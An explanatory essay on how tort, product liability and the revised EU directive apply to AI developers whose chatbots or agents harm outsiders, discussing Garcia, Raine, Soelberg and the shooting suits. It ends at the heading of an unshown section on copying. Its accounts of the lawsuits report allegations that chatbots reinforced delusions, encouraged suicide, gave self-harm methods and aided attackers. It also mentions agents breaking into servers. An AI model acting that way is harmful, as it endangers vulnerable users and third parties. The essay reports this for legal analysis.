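# Can existing liability, theft and hacking law make AI companies pay for the harm they cause to others?

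## What does it take to make a company bear the costs it puts on others?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people who have never bought anything from them. A fraudster can use a chatbot to write messages that trick a stranger into emptying their bank account. A company can copy an author's books to train a model, or release an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for its user) that breaks into somebody else's server. Whether the company pays for the harm depends largely on law much older than the technology, mainly tort law, which lets people sue over civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Copyright law, the law of theft and of unauthorised computer access, and statutes against unfair business conduct can also apply. Most of the court cases so far are in the United States.

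A judge in such a case mainly decides whether the defendant wronged the plaintiff, while an economist wants to know whether the prospect of paying will change how companies act in the future. That depends on how much they pay, how often, and for which harms.

Economists use the term negative externality for a cost that an activity puts on people who are not party to it and that the one who causes it does not pay. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which a company releases a powerful general-purpose model without checking carefully how people might misuse it. Within months, a criminal has used it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The owners of the ruined machines were never the company's customers, and their losses do not appear in its accounts, so it had no financial reason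 to consider those losses when it decided how much to spend on safeguards. The company would internalise the cost if it had to bear those losses itself and so took them into account in its decisions.

The aim is to prevent harm when doing so costs less than the damage. A safeguard that costs $2 million and prevents $1 million of damage wastes $1 million. But when the damage falls on others, which economists call an externality, the company also skips safeguards that are worth buying. Helbling's *Externalities* uses the example of a polluting factory to explain that the company also produces too much of whatever does the damage.

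### Charging for the harm, or bargaining over it

The classic remedy comes from the British economist Arthur Pigou. *The Economics of Welfare* considers cases where one person, while serving a paying customer, harms third parties who cannot enforce compensation. Pigou's examples include factory smoke, which dirties the neighbours' washing and damages their buildings, and a landowner's game rabbits, which overrun the farm next door. A contract between seller and customer cannot fix this, because the injured person is not a party to it. Pigou proposed that the state tax harmful activities and subsidise beneficial ones. If the tax equals the harm, the factory owner faces the full cost of the smoke and takes it into account when making decisions.

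Like a tax, damages in a lawsuit can make a company bear the costs it puts on others, but the company pays only after the harm occurs and only if somebody sues. A tax is the obvious choice for carbon emissions because officials can measure each ton. Nobody can measure the risk of a model release that way, which is one reason the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks liability directly addresses AI's core policy problem.

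*The Problem of Social Cost* (Ronald Coase, 1960) challenged the traditional focus on restraining the injurer. In Coase's example, a cattle-raiser's animals stray onto a neighbour's crops, and adding a third steer to a herd of two destroys another $3 of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to keep only two, so he gives up $3 by keeping the third. Either way, he keeps it only if the extra meat is worth more than $3. Once the law has settled who holds the right, the two of them will bargain to the same herd size whoever holds it, and the law's choice affects only who pays whom.

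That result holds only if bargaining costs nothing, an assumption Coase called very unrealistic. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When this costs more than the deal is worth, no deal happens, and the law's first assignment of rights decides the outcome. The worm is a very poor case for bargaining, because its victims do not know it will ruin their machines until it has done so. A publisher and an AI company, by contrast, can find each other and agree on a licence.

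Coase's other point, that harm is reciprocal, holds even when bargaining is impossible. Sparing the victim puts a cost on the injurer and the injurer's customers, and sometimes the victim could have avoided the damage more cheaply. Suppose a free update would have kept the worm out. If the developer must pay in full regardless, the machine's owner has little reason to install the update. The usual legal remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which the injurer pays only if the victim also took proper care (Shavell 2008, *Liability for Accidents*).

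### Losses that travel through prices

Not every loss a company causes is an external cost in the economist's sense. Friedman's *When a Pecuniary Externality Isn't* points out that when a physician opens a practice, the other physicians in town have to lower their fees, and patients gain what those physicians lose. Economists call this a pecuniary externality. Pigou had earlier rejected the idea that firms using a new production method should cover the losses of firms still using the old one, noting that by this fallacy the railways should have compensated the canals.

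An illustrator who loses commissions because her clients have switched to an image generator has suffered a loss of this type. The loss may ruin her, but her clients pay less for their pictures, and charging the developer for her lost income would discourage an improvement even where the gains exceed the losses. Whether she deserves help is a question of fairness, which the efficiency argument does not settle. If the developer copied her drawings to train the generator, she has a separate complaint about the copying.

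American courts draw a similar but rougher line in negligence cases. They generally refuse to compensate pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from injury to the plaintiff's body or property. Richard Posner's *Common-Law Economic Torts* gives the example of a builder whose crane falls through carelessness. If it lands on a shop, the shopkeeper can sue for the damage and for the profits lost during repairs. If it lands on the pavement and only blocks the door, she cannot recover her lost profits. Posner defends this rule partly on Pigou's ground, since the shop's customers buy elsewhere. He also argues that the builder cannot estimate such losses in advance or insure against them, and that allowing the shop's claim would mean allowing claims from its suppliers, its staff and the café next door.

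Still, Posner's argument works only when rival shops have room to serve the extra customers. If the crane falls at Christmas, when they are full, some of the loss is a real one that nobody else gains. Because the legal rule depends on physical damage rather than on whether anybody gained what the victim lost, it can deny compensation for such a loss. According to *The Comparative Law and Economics of Pure Economic Loss*, legal definitions of the rule often group unlike situations together, and in some of them refusing compensation is inefficient. Software can waste a great deal of time and money without breaking anything, so the rule is likely to deny compensation for real losses fairly often in AI cases.

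### How a lawsuit puts a price on harm

In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can seek prison or a fine. In a civil case, a plaintiff sues a defendant and usually has to show only that her version is more likely true than not. One act can lead to both, as when the state prosecutes a hacker and the server's owner also sues. Public authorities bring civil cases too, often for penalties. Damages usually go to the victim, and fines and penalties to the state. Who receives the money hardly matters for deterrence, as Craswell (1999) observes in *Deterrence and Damages*, because a company reacts to what it has to pay.

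Compensatory damages are meant to equal the plaintiff's loss. Punitive damages are an additional sum for especially bad conduct. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and disgorgement is an order to give up the profits of wrongful conduct. However, van der Merwe and colleagues note that most viable tort claims settle before judgment, with the defendant paying an agreed sum and the plaintiff dropping the case. A settlement costs the company money but leaves no ruling for the next plaintiff to rely on.

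To see how these payments affect a company's decisions, suppose a developer is considering a safeguard that costs $1 million. Without it, there is a 20 per cent chance of an accident that does $10 million of harm to outsiders. With it, the chance is 5 per cent. Expected harm (the probability times the loss) falls from $2 million to $0.5 million. That reduction of $1.5 million is more than the safeguard costs, so society is better off if the developer buys it.

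| What the company faces | Expected payout without safeguard | Expected payout with safeguard | Saving | Buys the $1m safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for all harm | $2.0m | $0.5m | $1.5m | Yes |
| One victim in five sues and wins | $0.4m | $0.1m | $0.3m | No |
| One in five, damages times five | $2.0m | $0.5m | $1.5m | Yes |
| Pays for all harm, but has only $4m | $0.8m | $0.2m | $0.6m | No |

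If only one victim in five sues and wins, the $1 million safeguard saves the company $0.3 million in damages, so the company doesn't buy it. Multiplying damages by five raises the saving to $1.5 million and restores the incentive. The general rule is to multiply the harm by one over the probability of having to pay. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, base their account of punitive damages on this rule. They argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. A multiplier of 3.5 would be enough to make the company buy this safeguard, but not an equally effective one costing $1.4 million, even though that one would also prevent more harm than it cost.

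The rule assumes that a company's chance of paying stays the same however it behaves. Craswell shows how much this assumption matters with an example in which a firm can spend money to make a toxic leak less severe, which also cuts its chance of being held liable from 25 to 10 per cent. In this case, the lower chance of liability gives the firm exactly the right incentive without a multiplier. The same effect would not be enough for the developer above, which would save only $0.4 million even if the safeguard made it completely immune from suit. But if the safeguard halved the chance of a successful suit, the right fixed multiplier would be about 4.3, so five would be a little too high.

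American courts do not in practice set damages this way. Most civil suits at common law (the law that judges make case by case) yield only compensation, and when a statute multiplies damages, as antitrust law does by three, it applies the same factor to every defendant. Judges deciding on punitive damages look mainly at how reprehensible the conduct was. Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, reports that the US Supreme Court has all but rejected deterrence as a basis for punitive damages, although the states keep some freedom to adopt it. The multiplier is therefore useful for measuring how far a remedy falls short, but courts are unlikely to apply it to a company.

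The last row of the table shows the judgment-proof problem. A company with only $4 million cannot pay $10 million in damages, so it ignores the other $6 million. Multiplying damages makes this worse, because a fivefold award would be $50 million, which fully deters only a company with at least that much to lose.

The rule so far, under which the company pays whenever it causes harm and somebody successfully sues, is strict liability. American law reserves it mainly for unusually dangerous activities, such as using explosives. The ordinary rule is negligence, under which the plaintiff must also prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Suppose every victim sues and the court treats the safeguard as reasonable care. The company will buy the safeguard, because it can spend $1 million and owe nothing, or skip it and expect to pay $2 million. But a 5 per cent chance of a $10 million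 accident remains, and the victims now bear that $0.5 million of expected harm. Negligence law can thus produce the right precautions while leaving others to bear part of the cost. Shavell concludes that the company will do too much of the activity, because it sees the activity as cheaper than it is. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a car crash, after which the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to everyone else on the road.

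### Four things a claim must supply

For a lawsuit to move a cost from the victims to the company, the claim has to supply all of the following.

1. A protected right. Courts must recognise the loss as a wrong to somebody. Injury to a person or damage to property nearly always qualifies, and a competitor's lost sales usually do not. Election interference is a serious harm on any view, but it does not translate easily into the kinds of injury that tort law covers.

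2. A plaintiff able to sue. In US federal courts she needs standing, which means a concrete injury of her own. She also needs a loss big enough to be worth the trouble. Shavell cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more on administration for each dollar a victim receives, and he gives the awkward case of a harm that a company could prevent for a hundredth of its size but that is smaller than the cost of suing. No suit comes, so no precaution does either. Diffuse harm, which falls thinly on many people, tends to fail here.

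3. Proof of cause and responsibility. A polluter owes for the cancers it caused and not for the others in the district, and Shavell defends this on economic grounds, because charging it for all of them could shut down production worth having. With AI the chain is long. It can run from the developer through a deployer (the company or person that puts the model to use) to a criminal, and the developer may escape if a court finds the criminal's misuse unforeseeable. A woman whose bank login a thief has stolen may never learn that AI was involved at all.

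4. A remedy about as large as the harm. Full compensation is already too little when many victims never recover, or when the company cannot pay. Some scholars would go further even in the simple case. As Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Costly Litigation and Optimal Damages*, recount, they argue that the injurer should cover the victim's legal costs too, since the accident caused those as well.

A company pays only if the claim against it succeeds on every point, so strength on one point does not make up for weakness on another. Suppose a type of claim has a 60 per cent chance of resting on a recognised right, a 60 per cent chance of finding a plaintiff who will sue, and a 60 per cent chance of surviving the fight over proof. If those chances are independent, the company pays about 22 per cent of the time, close to the one in five at which the developer in the example went without its safeguard.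 *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) gives four grounds for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules, and two of them are that the injurer might never be sued and might be unable to pay. A safety rule can require the $1 million safeguard in advance, if the regulator knows enough to ask for it.

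## When must an AI developer pay people injured by its product?

People who blame a chatbot for an injury or a death usually sue in American courts for both negligence, which requires showing that the company was careless, and product liability, which requires showing that its product was defective. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, brought both claims against its developer, OpenAI, in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

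Raine was a ChatGPT user, but in other suits the plaintiffs are victims of a user or the families of people a user killed. Many of them never dealt with OpenAI before the harm, so their cases are the clearest test of whether existing law makes a developer pay for harm to outsiders.

### The elements of negligence

A plaintiff in a negligence case must prove duty, breach, cause and damage. Duty means the defendant owed her reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, cite a standard summary of American tort law under which anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care. They apply this duty to companies that design, train or host a model, and say it covers foreseeable harm to third parties. An AI program does not have intentions in the way a person does, so a rule that required intention might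 leave nobody liable. They argue that courts should ask whether the people behind the program took reasonable steps to reduce the risk.

Breach means falling short of that care. Judge Learned Hand wrote the test as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the size of the loss, then leaving out the precaution is negligent when

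B < P × L.

Most precautions make an accident less likely without ruling it out, so it is useful to compare a precaution's burden with the reduction in expected loss. In the earlier example, a developer that skips the $1 million safeguard is negligent, because the safeguard would prevent $1.5 million of expected harm. A further safeguard that costs $0.8 million and cuts the chance of the $10 million accident from 5 to 1 per cent would prevent only $0.4 million of expected harm, so the developer can leave it out and still have taken reasonable care.

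Juries rarely see the formula. Judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful company would have done, and juries also give weight to evidence of what other companies do. This is a problem for plaintiffs because norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging, as Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* points out.

In theory, Hand's inequality also applies to the decision to release a model at all. The burden of holding a model back is whatever the company and its users would lose. Suppose a new model still carries $0.5 million of expected harm after all sensible safeguards, and its improvement over an older, harmless model is worth only $0.3 million. Releasing it would leave society $0.2 million worse off, so the developer should hold it back.

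Courts hardly ever reason this way. The plaintiff normally names a particular precaution, and the court weighs that one. To judge the release itself, a jury would have to weigh the value of everything millions of people do with the model against all the harm it causes, including harm to people who have not sued. A jury that has heard evidence about one death is badly placed to do that. Similarly, no court questions whether Weil's driver should have made the trip.

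Plaintiffs can make part of their case by arguing that the company should have taken a narrower precaution than withdrawing the model from everybody. They can argue that a few more weeks of testing would have revealed the fault. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes how eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 accuse it of rushing from one release to the next without enough testing. Plaintiffs can also argue that the company should have cut off one dangerous user, which costs almost nothing compared with a full withdrawal.

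The plaintiff must then show that the harm would not have happened without the breach, which is hard when a suicide has several possible causes. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a suit over the death of a 14-year-old boy, Sewell Setzer. According to the complaint, a therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder and attributed his troubles to social media, not knowing that he was using a chatbot. His mother says his behavior in the same months showed that he was addicted to the chatbot. A jury would have had to choose between these explanations or accept both.

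The harm must also be a foreseeable enough result of the breach, which lawyers call proximate cause. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that language models make this requirement hard to apply, because a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will make in reply to a new prompt, or which steps an agent will take to carry out a vague instruction. The law professor Anat Lior, whose work Yao discusses, answers that such failures are foreseeable as a class even if no particular one is. Ordinary tort doctrine supports Lior, since courts generally require a defendant to foresee the type of harm and not the exact chain of events. Yao accepts that Lior's argument helps to establish a duty, but objects that it does not settle how a court should divide the blame between developer and user.

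Damage is the easiest element to establish in these cases. Death and bodily injury plainly count. Courts are more cautious about mental distress without physical injury, and they usually refuse to compensate purely financial loss.

### Is a chatbot a defective product?

Product liability law developed around physical goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell gravely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product, though it suggested that software that fails to work as intended might be one. A chatbot is software, but the harm it causes often comes from what it tells people, as with the book.

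In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway held in the *Garcia* case that Character Technologies' chatbot app counts as a product where a claim rests on flaws in its design, but not where it rests on the "ideas or expressions" found in it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She also held that Garcia had properly alleged a duty of care. The company, founded by two former Google engineers, lets people talk to invented characters on its app. Setzer began using it in April 2023, talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and shot himself in February 2024, moments after the last exchange. Conway was ruling on the company's request to dismiss the suit, a stage at which a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

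Under this ruling, a plaintiff can base a claim on the lack of an age check or a character's insistence that it is a real person, but not on a view that the character expressed. This distinction is hard to apply to a model's tendency to agree with its user, because that tendency results from how the company trained the model but appears only in the words the model produces.

Courts use two main tests to decide whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits compared with a feasible alternative. This is close to applying Hand's inequality to a product. In many states, the plaintiff must prove that a reasonable alternative existed. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering*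 (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The Raines' complaint shows how a plaintiff can argue that a safer design was available. The family alleges that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material and could have used the same technology to stop conversations about self-harm. Alternative designs are easier to test for a chatbot than for a car, because engineers can run the old and new versions on the same conversations and count the failures. OpenAI could answer that a stricter version would also refuse people who need to talk about suicide safely, and the comparison would have to count those refusals.

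A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. The plaintiff has to show that a warning would have made a difference, which is plausible if it would have reached the parents of a 14-year-old, but much less so if it would have reached only a delusional adult. Ayres and Balkin add that a warning does not excuse careless design. A notice on the user's screen also does not protect an outsider whom the user attacks.

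Litigation over social-media addiction has tested the design theory more fully. To get around the rules that protect publishers, the plaintiffs blame the apps' features rather than the posts that children saw. In 2023, two judges disagreed over whether product liability law applied to those features. Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the California state cases, rejected the product liability claims but allowed negligence claims about the same features. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, assessed the features separately and treated some, such as parental controls, as products.

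Snap and TikTok settled before the first state trial, according to Associated Press' *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (January 2026). Meta and YouTube went to trial, and in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found both negligent and awarded the plaintiff, a young woman, about $6 million. In a federal case that several states brought, the judge mostly refused to decide for either side without a trial, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. Meta settled with state attorneys general in August. So a plaintiff can win on careless design even where a judge will not call the app a product. But verdicts and settlements do not bind other courts, and an appeals court could still reject the theory.

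### The chatbot suits so far

*Garcia* never reached a jury. Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed in principle to settle with several other families (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). Conway's ruling is therefore a trial judge's view of untested allegations, which other judges may follow but do not have to.

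Judge Conway's treatment of Google may turn out to be as important as the product question. Google did not make the app, but Conway allowed a claim against it as the maker of a component because Garcia alleged that Google had first built the underlying model and had supplied computing services that the app needed to run. According to the order in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), merely publishing similar technology would not have been enough. Garcia also alleged that a $2.7 billion deal, in which Google licensed the model and rehired the founders, left Character Technologies a shell. If a small developer cannot pay what it owes, suing the large company behind it is one way around the judgment-proof problem.

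Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly helped to distribute a defective product. The main evidence was that Google's staff had warned in earlier years that people would read too much into the model's words. The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objects that the judge could not, at this stage, consider what Google had since done to correct the problem. This is a fair objection to treating the ruling as evidence about Google. It also shows why plaintiffs gain so much by getting past this stage, since the company must then hand over its internal documents or settle.

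The cases against OpenAI have moved more slowly. San Francisco Superior Court's order of 3 February, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), brought twelve of them, including the Raines' suit, before one judge and paused challenges to the complaints. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October, lawyers filed four more private suits that they expect to join the group. On 1 December, the families were still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing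 OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). State suits, such as Florida's, rest largely on other laws.

### When the victim never used the chatbot

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). The suit is among those the San Francisco court has brought together.

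A separate federal suit concerns Soelberg's own death. OpenAI argued that it overlapped too much with the state case, but in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let it continue, partly because suicide differs from harm to a third party (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). He ruled on which court should hear which claims and did not decide whether OpenAI owed a duty to Soelberg or the third party.

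Product liability can cover bystanders like Adams. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car's drive shaft allegedly fell out and the car hit another one. California's Supreme Court allowed the people in the other car to sue the manufacturer, and remarked that bystanders need more protection than buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product or choose a different one. The same reasoning applies to a mother whose son talks to a chatbot. But a broken drive shaft makes a car swerve without anyone's decision, whereas Soelberg attacked his mother himself.

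Negligence law is particularly hard to apply to such attacks because Americans generally have no duty to protect a stranger from a third person's crime. Plaintiffs can avoid this rule by alleging that the company itself made the crime more likely, as the Adams estate does. Otherwise they need an exception. The most famous one comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that the therapist's relationship with his patient obliged him to take reasonable care to protect her.

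Seven suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026 would take this idea much further. The families sued in a San Francisco federal court in April. They allege that OpenAI failed to report the shooter to the authorities after flagging her account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026), and that ChatGPT's design is inherently dangerous (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*).

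OpenAI is not a therapist, although the Raines allege in their complaint that ChatGPT became their son's "confidant and therapist". A second obstacle for the families is *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), in which California's Supreme Court refused to require a warning where an offender had threatened to kill a child in the neighbourhood without saying which one. Someone planning a school shooting may not name a victim either. The families' best answer is that their case concerns what OpenAI did with knowledge it already had, and that a company can tell the police without knowing who the victims will be.

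Whether reporting counts as reasonable care also depends on how accurate the flags are. Suppose one flagged account in 10,000 leads to a shooting that does $100 million of harm, and the police would prevent half of such shootings if they were told. Each report would then prevent $5,000 of harm on average, and would be worth making if it cost less than that, including staff time, police time and the harm to innocent people visited by police. If only one flag in 100,000 were right, the figure would fall to $500. These numbers are invented, but a court applying Hand's test to the Tumbler Ridge cases would need real ones, which the developer has.

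A stalking victim who sued OpenAI in April 2026 has an easier argument. She says she told the company who the user was, described the fake clinical reports about her that he was writing with ChatGPT and sending to her family and colleagues, and asked it to step in. She says it chose not to. Her complaint, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), accuses OpenAI of giving access to people it knew or should have known were likely to endanger others. This resembles negligent entrustment, the rule under which someone who lends a car to a known drunk is liable for the crash. There was one identifiable victim, the company had notice, and the precaution was to lock one account. A judge ordered OpenAI on 13 April to keep the account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order did not decide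 whether OpenAI owes her damages.

A company without such notice has a stronger position. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in September 2026 to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. A ruling on that argument would affect outsiders' claims more than anything in *Garcia*, because Setzer was a customer the company could see and Conway did not have to consider a crime against someone else.

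### What the companies say in their defence

A developer may argue that the user caused the harm. Someone else's deliberate act can relieve a careless defendant of liability, but not when the risk of that act is what made the defendant careless. Ayres and Balkin therefore argue that designers should be responsible for foreseeable misuse, and they point out that OpenAI already programs ChatGPT to refuse some harmful requests. Having a filter for a danger is good evidence that the company foresaw it.

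Even when this defence fails, the user's fault can reduce what the developer owes. Under Proposition 51, which California voters passed in 1986, a defendant pays for non-economic harm, such as pain or the loss of a relative's companionship, only in proportion to its own share of fault. A California appeals court applied the rule in *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), where a jury put 75 per cent of the blame for an assault on the attacker and 20 per cent on the bar where it happened. If a jury valued a family's non-economic loss at $10 million and gave a developer 20 per cent of the fault, the developer would pay $2 million. The killer usually cannot pay the rest. The developer in the earlier example no longer found its safeguard worth buying when it had to pay for only one-fifth of the harm.

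**Section 230**, a provision of a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. It has protected social networks from many suits over users' posts. It is harder to apply to chatbots, because the developer's model writes the reply and the statute counts anyone even partly responsible for creating content as its provider. A company could argue that the model only rearranges its training data and the user's prompt, but that is a strained description of a personalised conversation lasting months.

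Plaintiffs can also avoid the provision by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of boys who died in a high-speed crash blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead because the parents were suing Snap as a product designer, not as a publisher. The defendants in *Garcia* relied mainly on free speech rather than the provision.

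**Free speech.** If the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, many of these claims could fail. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California court dismissed a suit by parents whose son had shot himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne records. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment likewise protected its users' right to receive what its characters said. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She wrote that the defendants had compared it with video games and social media without explaining why the similarities mattered.

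FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by a free-speech organisation, criticises this analysis as cursory and says that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The criticism has some force, because people read a chatbot's words for the same reasons they read a book's, and a user can have an interest in receiving those words regardless of who or what wrote them.

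First Amendment protection would not end every case. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which a murderer had followed closely. The publisher had conceded, for that case only, that it meant to help criminals, and no AI developer will concede that. Still, detailed help with a particular crime is very different from a song about despair. In the Florida State University case, the widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

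Ayres and Balkin would give chatbots less protection than human speakers. American law often requires proof of a guilty state of mind before it punishes speech, so that fear doesn't lead people to censor themselves. A program can't feel that fear, but a developer that faces damages whenever a conversation goes wrong has a reason to make its model refuse harmless requests too, which would deprive users of useful answers.

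**The AI acted on its own.** A California statute, AB 316, has barred this defence since January 2026. As Yao summarises it, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability merely because the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defences, such as that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The statute does not create a new claim, and the plaintiff must still prove negligence or a defect. The statute matters most for agents, which can take many steps that no person has approved, including breaking into computers.

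### Proving carelessness in an opaque system

All of this would matter less if developers had to pay regardless of fault. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that he does not expect judges to impose such a rule under current law, at least not those who think AI is useful to society. Without such a rule, plaintiffs would have to show that a company was careless in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its model. Calo still expects liability for carelessness to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

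His prediction fits the usual criteria for strict liability, which require that an activity stay dangerous even when people do it carefully and that few people engage in it. Unlike blasting, a chatbot with more than a billion users does not seem to meet the second criterion. Product liability is also called "strict", but this helps plaintiffs less than it seems to, because a design claim under the risk-utility test still depends on whether the company should have built the product differently.

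Lior argues that a plaintiff can prove fault without explaining what went wrong inside a model that even its own engineers do not fully understand. If a self-driving car runs a red light, she told Axios, a court can infer fault from the circumstances without examining the underlying data. Courts have long drawn such inferences from the kinds of accidents that rarely happen without carelessness.

The red light is an easy example because everybody knows what a car should do there, whereas it is much less clear how a chatbot should reply to a lonely teenager's four-hundredth message. However, a chatbot leaves a much better record than most accidents do. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the documented messages in the Raine, Shamblin and Soelberg cases as striking, and Yao proposes that courts use the log of an interaction as their main evidence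 of where it went wrong. In these cases, opacity is probably a smaller obstacle than the lack of an agreed standard for how a careful developer behaves. But the logs help only people who can get them, and a stranger harmed by a user may not know a log exists.

Some scholars think courts should decide when developers must pay, without new legislation. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general rules of tort and contract adapt better to new technology than hastily written statutes, which tend to favour established companies. *Garcia* gives him some support, since Conway applied ordinary doctrine to a chatbot. But courts adapt these rules by deciding cases, and settlements delay those decisions.

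### The European Union's revised directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but she doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

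The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to mental health, so a suicide or a diagnosed psychosis could qualify. It also covers damage to property and the destruction of data, unless the property or data served professional purposes. A bystander can claim on the same terms as a buyer. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the company's liability, which is nearly the opposite of California's rule on non-economic damages. If a case like Adams were brought in Europe, a judge would still have to decide whether the chatbot was defective. If it was, the developer could be liable for the full compensable loss and would have to pursue the killer's estate for a share.

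The biggest change is in proof. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that type of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. This last presumption goes further than Lior's argument from the red light, because it helps even when the failure is not obvious. The presumption based on safety rules will matter more once the main requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act take effect.

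The directive leaves several gaps. A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defence, but developers of new models will surely invoke it where it remains. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity. People also cannot claim under it for purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination alone.

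The directive also does not treat information as a product, which raises the same problem as the mushroom book. Under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Krone* (2021) that a newspaper was not defective merely because a health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer may argue that bad advice from a chatbot is information too. A claimant would answer, much as Garcia did, that her complaint is about the software that generated the advice.

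The AI Liability Directive, a companion proposal that the European Commission made in 2022, would have helped people whose losses fall into these gaps bring fault-based claims under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's breach of duty had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business whose servers an AI agent has damaged therefore gets no help from either directive and has to prove its case under the ordinary rules of whichever member state's law applies.

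## What do AI developers owe for copying other people's work?

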